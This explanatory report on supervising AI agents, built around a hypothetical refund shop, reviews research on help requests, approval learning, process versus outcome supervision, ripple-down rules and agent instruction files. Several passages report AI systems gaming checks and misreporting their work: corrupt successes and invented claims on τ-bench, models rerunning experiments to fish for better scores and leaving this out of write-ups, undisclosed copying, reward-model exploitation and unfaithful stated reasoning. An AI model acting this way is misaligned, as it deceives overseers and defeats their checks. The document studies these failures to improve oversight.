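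Kelly and colleagues' program consisted of several neural networks, and they used the disagreement among the networks to measure the program's uncertainty. They recorded this uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the values to get a threshold. In simulation, the program collided 12 times as often when it started from situations above the threshold as from those below it. A supervisor's takeovers can therefore be used to set the level of uncertainty at which the software should later request help.

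The arrangement needs a supervisor who watches constantly and reacts fast. Kelly and colleagues rule it out for tasks where a human can't spot danger quickly. Much office work is like this. For example, an employee can't step in to stop a refund that has already gone out.

#### The software asks

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot requests help when a situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement among several networks, and risk as one minus a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task from the current position. A refund request in an unfamiliar language would be novel. A customer with two orders for the same lamp would be familiar but risky, because a small mistake would spoil the result.

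The supervisor sets a budget, for example 1% of steps. The algorithm then places both thresholds so that only the top 1% of past values exceed them. It returns control to the robot when the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the estimated risk has fallen below its usual level. This risk condition is stricter than the one for calling the human, so control doesn't pass back and forth every few seconds.

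Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on a simulated robot that had to thread a ring over a peg. After training, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the human had chosen when to intervene. A robot trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 24, even though it had received extra demonstrations to roughly match the average amount of human help in the other methods. This is fairly direct evidence that robots learn more from corrections than from the same amount of new demonstrations. However, the corrections have to come at useful moments, because a robot trained with an older method, which asked for help whenever it predicted that its action would differ from the human's, also succeeded in only 24. Robots that asked for help based only on novelty or only on risk succeeded in 49. The difference between 73 and 57 is harder to interpret, because ThriftyDAgger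 required about twice as many human actions per successful training run.

This method may mainly benefit the supervisor. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average when they used this method to ask for help, and participants played a card-matching game between requests. The robots completed 5.1 when participants had to watch all three and choose when to step in, which left no time for a game.

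#### Which to use first

Software that asks for help is useful only if it asks about the cases it would get wrong, and it won't ask when it is confident in a wrong answer. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes KnowNo, a method by Ren and co-workers in which a robot asks for help when its confidence falls below a set threshold, with a statistical guarantee on how often it succeeds. Such guarantees hold only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Fixed triggers don't depend on the software's confidence, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data and irreversible operations among them.

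The shop can measure whether the requests are good enough only while an employee still reads every decision. In March, reviewing all 1,000 decisions caught 80 errors and left the shop $2,000 better off. Suppose the software had marked 100 of those decisions as doubtful, including 60 of the 80 errors. Reading only the marked decisions would have cost $200 and prevented $3,000 in losses, a net gain of $2,800. If the marked decisions had included only 30 of the errors, the net gain would have been $1,300. Reading only the marked decisions would have matched the gain from a full review if they had included 44 errors. The shop should therefore start with an employee reading every decision, have the software mark doubtful cases from the first day, and rely on the marks only once it knows how many errors they miss.

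### Whether interventions fall over time

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) describe Sirius, a system that keeps learning while the robot works. They tested it on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a tool on a hook, and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. An operator watched throughout and took over when needed, so the human and robot together always finished the task. After each of three rounds, the system retrained on all the data it had collected.

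In retraining, Liu and colleagues gave the operator's takeovers half of the total weight. They gave none to the 15 robot actions before each takeover, about two seconds, assuming that the operator had seen something going wrong but needed time to react. The share of work done by the human fell over the rounds in all four tasks. They also tested the robot without help after each round, and its success rate rose, so at least part of the fall reflects real improvement rather than a more relaxed operator. Each task had one operator, who still had to watch constantly.

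*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for an operator to watch constantly. Its detector compares the robot's progress with human demonstrations and calls an operator when the two differ too much. The robot then moves back to an earlier position, and the operator resets the scene and takes over. Training for each of four real robot tasks (pouring marbles, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel) started from 50 demonstrations. Over three rounds, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, against 8.8 for Sirius, though ARMADA started with a higher rate and so had more room to improve. Its success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain under Sirius.

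The detector was right almost 95% of the time on average, but in one set of mug trials it caught only 78% of failures. Some failures also continued after all the corrections. The robot kept misjudging which way the mug was turned, and showing it the right movement doesn't help if it can't detect where the handle is. The same would apply to refund software that can't read a blurred receipt. If an employee corrects the same error every week, the cause may be the software's input rather than its decisions.

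Language-model agents show the same drift into unfamiliar situations. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured it in agents that repair software. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) had a small model and its teacher take turns at such repairs, while the teacher supplied the right action for the situations they reached. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model scored 27.3%, ahead of typical published systems twice its size. These results support the theory but give little indication of how much human supervision a company would save.

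### Learning which actions need a human

An employee who has approved 200 refunds for late parcels under $30 may reasonably wonder why the software still asks for approval. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes using such answers to learn which actions need a human. Like Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk, Ou's system has two thresholds, but it predicts whether the supervisor would approve what the software is about to do, whereas the mail clerk predicted what the user would do.

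Let x stand for a proposed action together with its circumstances. The model assumes that

probability of approval = Φ(f(x))

where f(x) is the supervisor's tolerance for the action, which nobody observes directly, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A tolerance of 0 gives 50%, and a tolerance of 2 gives about 98%. The system estimates f from past approvals and denials. Each answer also counts as evidence about similar actions, and recent answers count for more than old ones. If the predicted probability of approval is above the upper threshold, the system allows the action. If it is below the lower one, it blocks the action, and in between it asks. With thresholds of 10% and 90%, for example, the system would ask about nearly everything at first. An unfamiliar kind of action always starts in the middle.

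Ou tested this on 1,500 simulated decisions about 18 software tools, with a simulated supervisor whose tolerance changed abruptly halfway through. In the phase that included the change, the system decided 68% of actions by itself and was right in 97.3% of them. Over the scored part of the run, it asked 508 questions, compared with the 940 needed to approve every action. It was also correct 98.7% of the time on a combination it had never asked about, writing a file to a test folder, compared with 66.7% for a version that learned about each tool separately.

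Asking about randomly chosen cases did no worse than asking the same number of questions about the most uncertain ones (78.4% accuracy against 76.5%), even though the design was based on the expectation that uncertain cases would teach the system fastest. Ou explains that once the system is confident about some kind of action, it stops asking about it, so it doesn't learn when the supervisor changes their mind. The shop can guard against this by sending the employee a few random cases alongside the doubtful ones.

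The simulation could not reveal whether the supervisor's approvals were right, and the system learns from them either way. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took people through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which overstepped the agent's task. People who had to approve actions one by one still approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. A system that learned from those answers would learn to allow overreach without asking. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) rightly treats repeated approvals only as a sign that an action *may* be safe to automate. The shop should also compare the approvals with what happened afterwards, such as complaints and chargebacks, and should not let any learned rule override its list of exclusions.

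### Approving an action or a plan

A six-step refund could need six approvals if an employee approves each step separately, even though five of the steps may only read records. The employee can instead approve the whole plan once. For example, the software might propose to look up the order, check the delivery date, pay the refund if the parcel was more than ten days late, and write to the customer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes this approach for plans above a risk threshold. A human approver receives a summary of the plan, and the agent waits for their decision.

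Plan approval lets the employee catch a wrong approach before the software starts work. An employee who approves one step at a time may miss the problem, because each step can look sensible even when the whole does not. But the employee approves the plan before anyone knows what the software will find. If the lookup returns two orders, the plan doesn't specify which one to refund. A summary may also leave out the detail that would have worried the employee.

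The overreach experiment gives some indirect evidence here. In an analysis of the first 94 participants, the group that wrote four general rules before the day began blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved actions one by one. Only 16 of those participants had written rules, and rules differ from plans, but both require a person to judge actions they haven't yet seen.

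Users can combine the two kinds of approval. In Magentic-UI, a research interface that Cheng and colleagues describe, they work out a plan with the agent and also approve particular actions. The shop can sensibly approve the plan once for each kind of request, let the software read records freely, and approve each payment with the amount, the order and the card in view.

### Choosing the early cases

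Suppose the shop gives the software 100 live or archived requests in its first weeks while the staff handle the rest as before. If the shop takes requests as they come, the 100 will probably include few of the expensive kinds, because those are rare.

| Kind of request | Requests a month | Cost of one error | In 100 taken as they come | In 100 chosen on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 900 | $30 | 90 | 40 |
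| $100 to $300 | 80 | $150 | 8 | 30 |
| Above $300 | 20 | $550 | 2 | 20 |
| Forged receipts, old or invented | almost none | varies | 0 | 10 |

If the software gets a quarter of the large claims wrong, a sample of two will show no error more than half the time (0.75 × 0.75 = 56%), but a sample of twenty will show none only about once in 300 attempts. Errors on large claims also cause the most loss. If the employee corrects 2 of the 40 small claims (5%), 3 of the 30 medium ones (10%) and 5 of the 20 large ones (25%), a full month at those rates would cost the shop $1,350 in errors on small claims, $1,200 on medium ones and $2,750 on large ones. The large claims would cause just over half of the loss, though they make up only 2% of requests. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, likewise warn that a medical system of acceptable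 average quality can still be dangerous if its worst errors fall on high-risk patients.

Because the set was chosen deliberately, its overall correction rate doesn't describe the shop's normal work. The employee corrected 10 of the 90 genuine requests, or 11%, but weighting each kind of request by its share of the month's requests gives 5.8%. The shop should record the kind of request beside every decision so that it can do this calculation.

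The small claims should still come from a random draw. People can list only the rare cases they have thought of, and a random draw sometimes turns up another, such as a customer who wants a refund for a lamp that was a gift. The staff can also add cases from experience. Requests that new employees used to get wrong are worth including, and so are pairs on either side of a rule, such as a return on day 30 and one on day 31.

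## Judging the process as well as the result

An employee who reviews these early cases will naturally check whether the software made the right decisions. But the software can refund the right customer without confirming the customer's identity. A process check, which inspects the steps and information behind a result, can find this kind of fault before it costs the shop money.

### What a process check inspects

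Suppose the software correctly refunds $80 for a broken vase. The employee can still look for faults in four places.

| What the employee inspects | Possible fault behind a correct refund | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Information consulted | The software read last year's returns policy, which happens to give the same answer | List of files opened |
| Steps taken or skipped | It paid without matching the customer to the order | List of lookups |
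| Permissions used | It opened the customer's other orders, which it didn't need | Access log |
| Reasons given | It wrote that the courier had confirmed the damage, but it never contacted the courier | Message compared with the log |

The fault in the last row doesn't show in a plain list of actions, because every action on the list may be fine. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) therefore checks an agent's actions against the rules, what it told the customer about the rules against the rules themselves, what it claimed to have done against what it did, and the facts it reported against the data it had retrieved. These checks require the shop to store the policy text, the retrieved records and the messages alongside the list of actions.

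### Why a skipped step shows sooner than a loss

Suppose the software skips the identity check in 10% of runs, and one skip in 50 lets an impostor collect someone else's refund as store credit. A loss then occurs in 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of runs. On average, the first skipped check comes after about 10 runs and the first loss after about 500.

If the employee reviews 100 executions, there is an 82% chance (0.998 to the power of 100) that none of them led to a loss. The chance that none of them contains a skipped check is less than 1 in 30,000. In practice, losses are even harder to detect than these figures suggest, because the impostor won't complain and the shop may not hear from the real customer for weeks.

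Process checks also show sooner whether a correction has worked. If the shop changes the software's instructions and the share of skipped checks falls to 5%, the next 200 executions will contain about 10 skips instead of 20. Losses would fall from about two a month to one, and the shop would need many months to tell whether that drop was just chance.

The one-in-50 figure also depends on who is sending the requests. If fraudsters discover the gap and one skip in five becomes costly, losses rise from two a month to 20 without any change in the software. Earlier results would give little warning of this.

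This reasoning holds only if the skipped step matters. The software doesn't need to ask a customer for a delivery date it has already read in the courier's records. Completing every step also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since the software can open the photograph of the vase and mistake an old crack for fresh damage.

### Correct results by unacceptable means

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents succeed improperly on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agent receives the company's written policy, and the benchmark scores mainly outcomes, such as whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database. Three language models from 2025 attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then judged each transcript using the policy and the reference solution. Cao and colleagues call a success corrupt if it fails any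 of their four comparisons, or if the agent ignored a customer's stated wish or left a question unanswered without explanation.

| Model, online shop tasks | Successes | Successes without a violation | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |

A company choosing between Kimi and Mistral on results alone would have picked Mistral, which broke the rules far more often. The results were even worse over repeated attempts. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of the shop tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%. In the airline tasks, the share of corrupt successes ranged from 27% to 78%.

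These figures treat all violations alike, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, though some are much more serious than others. In the airline tasks, actions that broke policy made up between 24% and 35% of each model's violations. Many of the rest were false statements, such as a misstated rule or an invented flight detail, and GPT-5 repeatedly promised actions that it then didn't carry out. The refund shop would worry more about paying an impostor than about telling a customer the wrong return deadline.

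They also checked all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. Few of these were therefore false alarms, but the check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own transcripts, which may have made its results look better than they were.

Agents also make the opposite mistake and report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success and finds that language models acting as judges systematically miss it, while a simple classifier built for the purpose catches it. The shop should therefore check its bank records for the refund rather than rely on the software's message that it issued one.

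Newer and far more capable models still have these problems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether a model could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one it had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

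Both models' write-ups contained stronger claims than this. When progress stalled, the models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Refund software would do something similar if it queried a fraud-scoring service ten times and recorded only the most favourable answer.

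The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating or confusion. They also tested GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human method in training. It searched the starting code for the method's name and built on a partial copy of the method, which it didn't mention in its write-up.

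Counting improper successes can change a measurement enormously. The evaluator METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Sol was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

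### Feedback on steps in training

Developers face the same choice when they train a model. They can reward only the final answer (outcome supervision) or give feedback on each step (process supervision).

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school mathematics problems. One model learned from rewards for correct final answers, and another learned to imitate full solutions written by people. The models gave wrong final answers about equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems respectively. However, 19.8% of the first model's correct answers came from solutions with at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One such solution, to a problem about face masks, included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The human raters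 often disagreed about what counted as a wrong step, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that process supervision also led to more correct final answers. The researchers trained checkers rather than the model that solved the problems. The solver wrote many solutions to each competition-level problem, and the checker picked the one it rated highest. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps to train the process checker, and its choices were correct on 78.2% of test problems. On recent exam questions, which the models couldn't have seen in training, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a checker trained only on final answers.

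The two checkers had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which both learned from the same solutions and a large checker supplied the labels instead of people. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. They think Uesato and colleagues saw no such advantage because that study used much less process feedback, and a little process feedback works about as well as a lot of outcome feedback.

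In its smaller experiment, "Let's Verify Step by Step" also estimates that a label from the large checker was about 2.6 times as useful when most of the labelled solutions were wrong ones that a small checker had scored highly. If the same is true of human feedback, the shop's employee should explain the plausible mistakes in the most detail.

#### Whether training needs labels for every step

Later work has made human labels for each step look less necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally much harder. Suppose the shop has many executions that combine steps in different ways, and knows only a total score for each. A regression can then estimate how much each step contributed. In their result, the error in judging a new way of working is at most proportional to

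H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of executions, and C measures how much more often the new way of working takes particular steps than the recorded executions did. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps can require up to eight times as many executions.

The proof assumes that the total is the sum of the steps' true scores, so a bad step always lowers it. In the shop, 49 of 50 skipped identity checks leave the result unchanged, and a score based on losses would barely reflect them. The theorem therefore doesn't remove the need to look for skipped checks.

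Experiments partly agree with the theory. Uesato and colleagues found that a checker trained only on final answers agreed with human labels on individual steps 85% of the time, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to produce a strong step checker from outcome labels alone. But a solution's outcome is an unreliable label for any single step. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, in 1,000 solutions by a small model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that rewarding the process worked better than rewarding outcomes alone for agents that analyse data.

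#### Gaming the step scores

A model can also learn to exploit a checker that scores its steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained only on such scores learned to give empty or nonsensical responses that the checker rated highly. With a different checker, it put the whole solution into one long step. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using these scores as the main reward.

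Rewarding both the process and the result seems to help. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model trained only on process rewards produced steps that were individually plausible but contradicted each other, while training only on outcome rewards led to arithmetic and derivation errors. Models trained on a mixture of the two made fewer catastrophic errors.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned checker with fixed checks written as code. The shop's equivalent would be a payment system that blocks payment unless the log contains an identity lookup for the same customer. A well-worded explanation can't satisfy this check, but the software could still run the lookup and ignore the result.

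#### Why refunds differ from mathematics

Most of these studies used mathematics problems, so they probably understate how often a correct result comes from a bad process. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so faulty reasoning seldom produces the right one. When a model only has to choose the better of two texts, a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers with faulty reasoning were very rare in mathematics. In choices between two texts, the rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model. A refund decision is also usually a choice between two answers, so the shop should expect many correct decisions based on poor reasoning.

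### Ought's case for supervising the process

Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, made a more general case for process supervision in *The spectrum* (2022). It points out that for many important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, nobody can wait for the outcome. People already judge the process in such cases. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, although they had not seen a series of similar telescopes succeed. Ought proposed dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, so that people can demonstrate and judge each one. In a review of medical studies, for example, one short task is to decide whether a study's participants resemble the patient.

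The other argument is that training a system on outcomes can reward it for gaming the measure of success. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that aims for high user satisfaction and steers its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action separately, the assistant gains nothing from that steering.

Ought concedes that training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve its score on that measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. A reader commenting on a forum copy of Ought's post suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome more precisely.

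The argument about waiting for outcomes applies to only part of the shop's work. An employee can use the courier's website to check a decision about a late parcel the same day, but may never learn that a customer forged a receipt. When a learned model scores the steps, the argument about gaming is weaker than Ought suggests, because the model that earned high scores for empty responses was gaming a process measure.

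### How far to rely on stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that most of the computation happens inside the neural network and that this text need not represent it, so a supervisor may be wrong to read the text as a record of how the model reached its decision.

To test whether a model reports its reasoning honestly, researchers plant a hint in a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, its reasoning should mention the hint. A 2025 study by Anthropic, summarised in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had influenced them. For some kinds of hint, their reasoning was faithful in only 25% of cases. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compares the reasoning text with the answer the user sees, and finds that the two diverge when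 a model follows a misleading hint. It also cites evidence that some models settle on an answer early and then keep writing as if they were still working it out.

Another way to test written reasoning is to cut it short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably had little to do with the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a review of such work, reports that the faithfulness of reasoning depends on the model and the task. One study it covers found that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, but the study tested only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. Better training for correct answers won't necessarily make reasoning more faithful, as the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states.

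Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because it sometimes reveals a fault. Fable 5's remark about fishing for better checkpoints was strong evidence against its results, although the absence of such a remark would have been much weaker evidence in their favour. The shop should therefore keep the reasoning text and have the employee follow up any leads from it in the log.

The employee can also test a stated reason. Suppose the software writes that it refused a claim because the parcel arrived 45 days ago, outside the 30-day limit. The employee resubmits the claim with the delivery date changed to five days ago. If the software still refuses, the delivery date was not the whole reason, and the employee should look for another reason. Even a reason that passes this test may not hold when nobody is checking, because software can behave differently when it is observed.

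### When an unfamiliar step is better

A supervisor who marks every unusual step as a fault may train the software to stop using a good method. Suppose the employee always starts a damage claim by looking at the photograph, while the software starts by counting how many other customers have reported broken vases from the same delivery. Ten similar reports in a week are better evidence of bad packing than one blurred photograph.

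The shop can avoid this mistake by separating required steps from customary ones. Identity checks, spending limits and truthful messages to customers are required even when the result would have been the same without them. The order in which the software reads the records is only customary, so the shop should judge it by results, for example by running both orders on old claims with known answers. Even written requirements can be too narrow. Cao and colleagues found that some tasks in τ-bench left out legitimate ways of helping the customer.

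Insisting on steps that people understand can have drawbacks. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can improve a layout by measuring its area and power use, while feedback on each step would require detailed expert knowledge. Ought describes MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at an expert level from outcomes alone, without human games to imitate. In the mathematics experiments, the drawbacks seem to have been small or absent. When Uesato and colleagues added rewards for correct answers to the training of a model that imitated human solutions, wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while faulty reasoning hardly changed. Lightman and colleagues got better answers by supervising the steps.

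### Dividing effort between process and result

Process checks take time. Suppose that reading the full log of one refund costs the shop $6, compared with $2 for checking the decision.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. The shop can make this more exact for each kind of fault. Let h be the share of faults in the process that spoil the result. Reading logs is the cheaper way to find the fault when

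cost of a process check × h < cost of a result check

For the skipped identity check, h is 1/50, and $6 × 1/50 is $0.12, far below $2, so reading logs is cheaper. The employee will read about 10 logs, which costs $60, before finding the first skip. Finding the first loss would take about 500 result checks and cost $1,000, even if the employee could recognise an impostor from the decision alone. But opening the wrong customer's order might spoil the result nine times in ten. In that case $6 × 0.9 is $5.40, which is above $2, so checking results is cheaper.

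The shop won't know h at first but can estimate it by following up a sample of faults, for example by contacting the customers behind 100 payments made without an identity check. For faults that do harm in themselves, such as reading private records or lying to a customer, the shop should check the process even if h is zero.

The shop should first automate the check of every required step that leaves a trace in its own systems, and run it on all 1,000 executions a month. The employee should then check the process for faults that show up late or seldom spoil the result, and check the result for faults that show up quickly and usually spoil it. The employee should also read some randomly chosen logs in full, to catch faults that nobody has listed. A budget of $300 a month would cover reading 50 logs. Thirty might come from payments for damage claims, where forgery is hard to see in the result,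 and 20 from a random draw across all requests.

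## Correcting the behaviour by tuning its rules

An employee who reverses a wrong refund decision fixes it for one customer, but the next similar claim will go wrong in the same way unless the employee also corrects the behaviour that produced the decision. A correction can spoil decisions the behaviour used to get right, so the shop has to test each correction and work out how much of the behaviour's old record still applies.

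### What a supervisor can change

| What changes | Time needed | Decisions affected | How to undo it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Minutes | Possibly any, depending on how the software interprets them | Delete the sentence | Unrelated decisions change too |
| Exception rule in code | Minutes, if the rule is simple | Only cases that meet its conditions | Switch the rule off | The conditions are too broad |
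| Confidence threshold | Seconds | Cases between the old and new thresholds | Restore the old value | More errors get through, or more needless questions |
| Stored examples | Seconds | Mostly cases that resemble the example | Remove the example | An untypical example misleads |
| The model itself, by retraining | Hours to weeks | Possibly all | Reinstall the old version, if the shop kept it | Other skills get worse |

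A new threshold only changes which answers the employee sees before they take effect; it doesn't correct them. Retraining suits faults that nobody can put into words, such as a robot's clumsy grip, but a lighter change is usually better when the employee can say what went wrong. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) decided against retraining a language model for each user because it is expensive and may harm performance on other tasks. They also pointed out that the developer's safety tests no longer show that a model is safe once someone has retrained it.

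### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules, the best-documented way for an expert to correct software while supervising it, long predate language models. From 1984, the Garvan Institute in Sydney used a program, Garvan ES1, to add comments to patients' laboratory reports. Its rules were hard to maintain, which led Paul Compton and his co-workers to develop the method. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, says Compton and Jansen had noticed how the institute's experts responded when someone questioned a conclusion. The experts gave a justification that depended on the context, rather than reporting how they had reached the conclusion. With ripple-down rules, an expert therefore only has to say what makes one case different from another. Compton classes the method as a type of apprentice learning in *Ripple Down Rules*, a short description on a university website.

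Richards explains the procedure with animals:

1. A wrong case appears. The system has one rule that croaking animals are frogs and another that animals with black spots are leopards. It meets a toad, which croaks and has black spots and short back legs, and classifies it as a frog.
2. The expert gives the right answer.
3. The expert names a difference. The system kept the frog that prompted the frog rule, so it can compare the two animals. The expert picks a feature that only the toad has, such as short back legs.
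4. The system attaches an exception to the frog rule, so that a croaking animal with short back legs is a toad. The frog rule itself stays as it was.
5. The system checks the stored cases. The original frog doesn't have short back legs, so it still comes out as a frog.

The system checks the exception only after the frog rule applies, so the exception can't affect an animal that doesn't croak. Compton and Jansen called the stored cases "cornerstone cases" and rechecked all of them after every change.

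Comparing two cases also makes the expert's job easier. In a sample dialogue that Lieberman and Maulsby compiled from two users' sessions, Turvy asks what is different about the name "van Lehn", and the user answers "Hmm". The user can confirm the relevant feature only after Turvy suggests that it might be the lower-case "van". Lieberman and Maulsby concluded that an agent should offer a guess instead of asking users why they did something.

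Later systems could draw several conclusions about one case, which meant that a new rule might apply to many stored cases by mistake. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, by Kang, Preston and Compton, describes how an expert deals with these cases one at a time. The system shows how the new case differs from one stored case, and the expert picks a distinguishing feature to add to the rule. The system drops every stored case that this feature excludes, then repeats the step with one of the remaining cases until none is left. A stored case may stay if the new conclusion is also right for it. The process may take several rounds. For example, if the new claim is for an expensive gift, and the stored cases are a cheap gift and an expensive lamp that the customer bought for herself, the rule needs both "expensive" to exclude the cheap gift and "gift" to exclude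 the lamp.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on chess, tic-tac-toe and medical data from Garvan ES1, with a program in place of the human expert. Systems built this way made about as many errors as one produced by a machine-learning program, except when the simulated expert picked features at random. The rules built from random features had passed the same check against stored cases, so the check prevents some damage but can't detect whether the expert picked a relevant feature.

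### PEIRS and its successors

PEIRS, the first such system in routine use, wrote comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a book appendix, gives its figures. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS commented on about 100 of them. It started routine work with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, so roughly nine-tenths of its rules were added after it went live. A pathologist checked the comments throughout, which is close to approval before each action. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that couldn't exchange cases with it.

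Members of the same group founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose customers build their own sets of rules. According to the appendix, there are more than 800 sets in use and more than 28 million patient reports a year. Laboratories issue over 80% of the patient-specific reports without a human check, and users can set the level of checking. These figures come from the company's website, and the appendix discloses that Compton owns a small share of the company.

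The time needed to add rules is well documented because the company logged its users' activity. Pathologists typically take a minute or two to add a rule. For one set that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, they spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which analyses such logs, found that experts kept adding rules for years and could do so very quickly however large or old the set was. A shop can therefore expect new special cases to keep turning up long after the correction rate has fallen.

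The speed of correction is much better established than the accuracy of the result. A set of slides also called *Ripple Down Rules* covers seven sets of rules at a large private pathology practice. Its pathologists added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, or 77 seconds per rule, while the system interpreted 6,302,456 cases, about 380 for each new rule. The slides give an error rate of 0.2%, with 1.3% in brackets, and put a question mark beside the word "error". If both are shares of all cases, they amount to about 13,000 and 82,000 faulty interpretations.

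Some evidence suggests that an expert's reasons hold up on unfamiliar cases. The appendix describes an IBM project that compared ripple-down rules with statistical learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. The methods did about equally well on addresses from the part of India that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole country, presumably because the people who wrote the rules knew what an address should look like.

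### Corrections to language-model agents

A language model can turn a correction into a written instruction by itself. Gao and colleagues built CIPHER, a system that learns from users' edits to its drafts. When a user edits a draft heavily, the model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points", and stores it with a representation of the document. For a new document, the system finds the most similar earlier documents, for example five, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. The user can read and edit the descriptions.

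A test of CIPHER used 200 documents to summarise and 200 emails to write, with GPT-4 playing a user whose preferences depended on the source of the text. Compared with a system that learned nothing, the best versions of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Two simpler methods inferred a single preference and applied it to every document, though it was often right for only some of them. On summaries, these methods required 20% and 35% more editing than the system that learned nothing. An employee who softens the wording of one refusal to a bereaved customer could cause the same problem if the software then softens every refusal.

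Instruction files for coding agents are a more recent version of the same idea. Software developers keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, that describes a project and how the agent should work on it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written such a file and 300 tasks from well-known projects that had none. With files written by language models, success rates were 2% lower on the first set and 0.5% lower on the second. With developers' own files, they were 2.4% higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. The models' files made tasks 20% to 23% more expensive, and the developers' files up to 19%.

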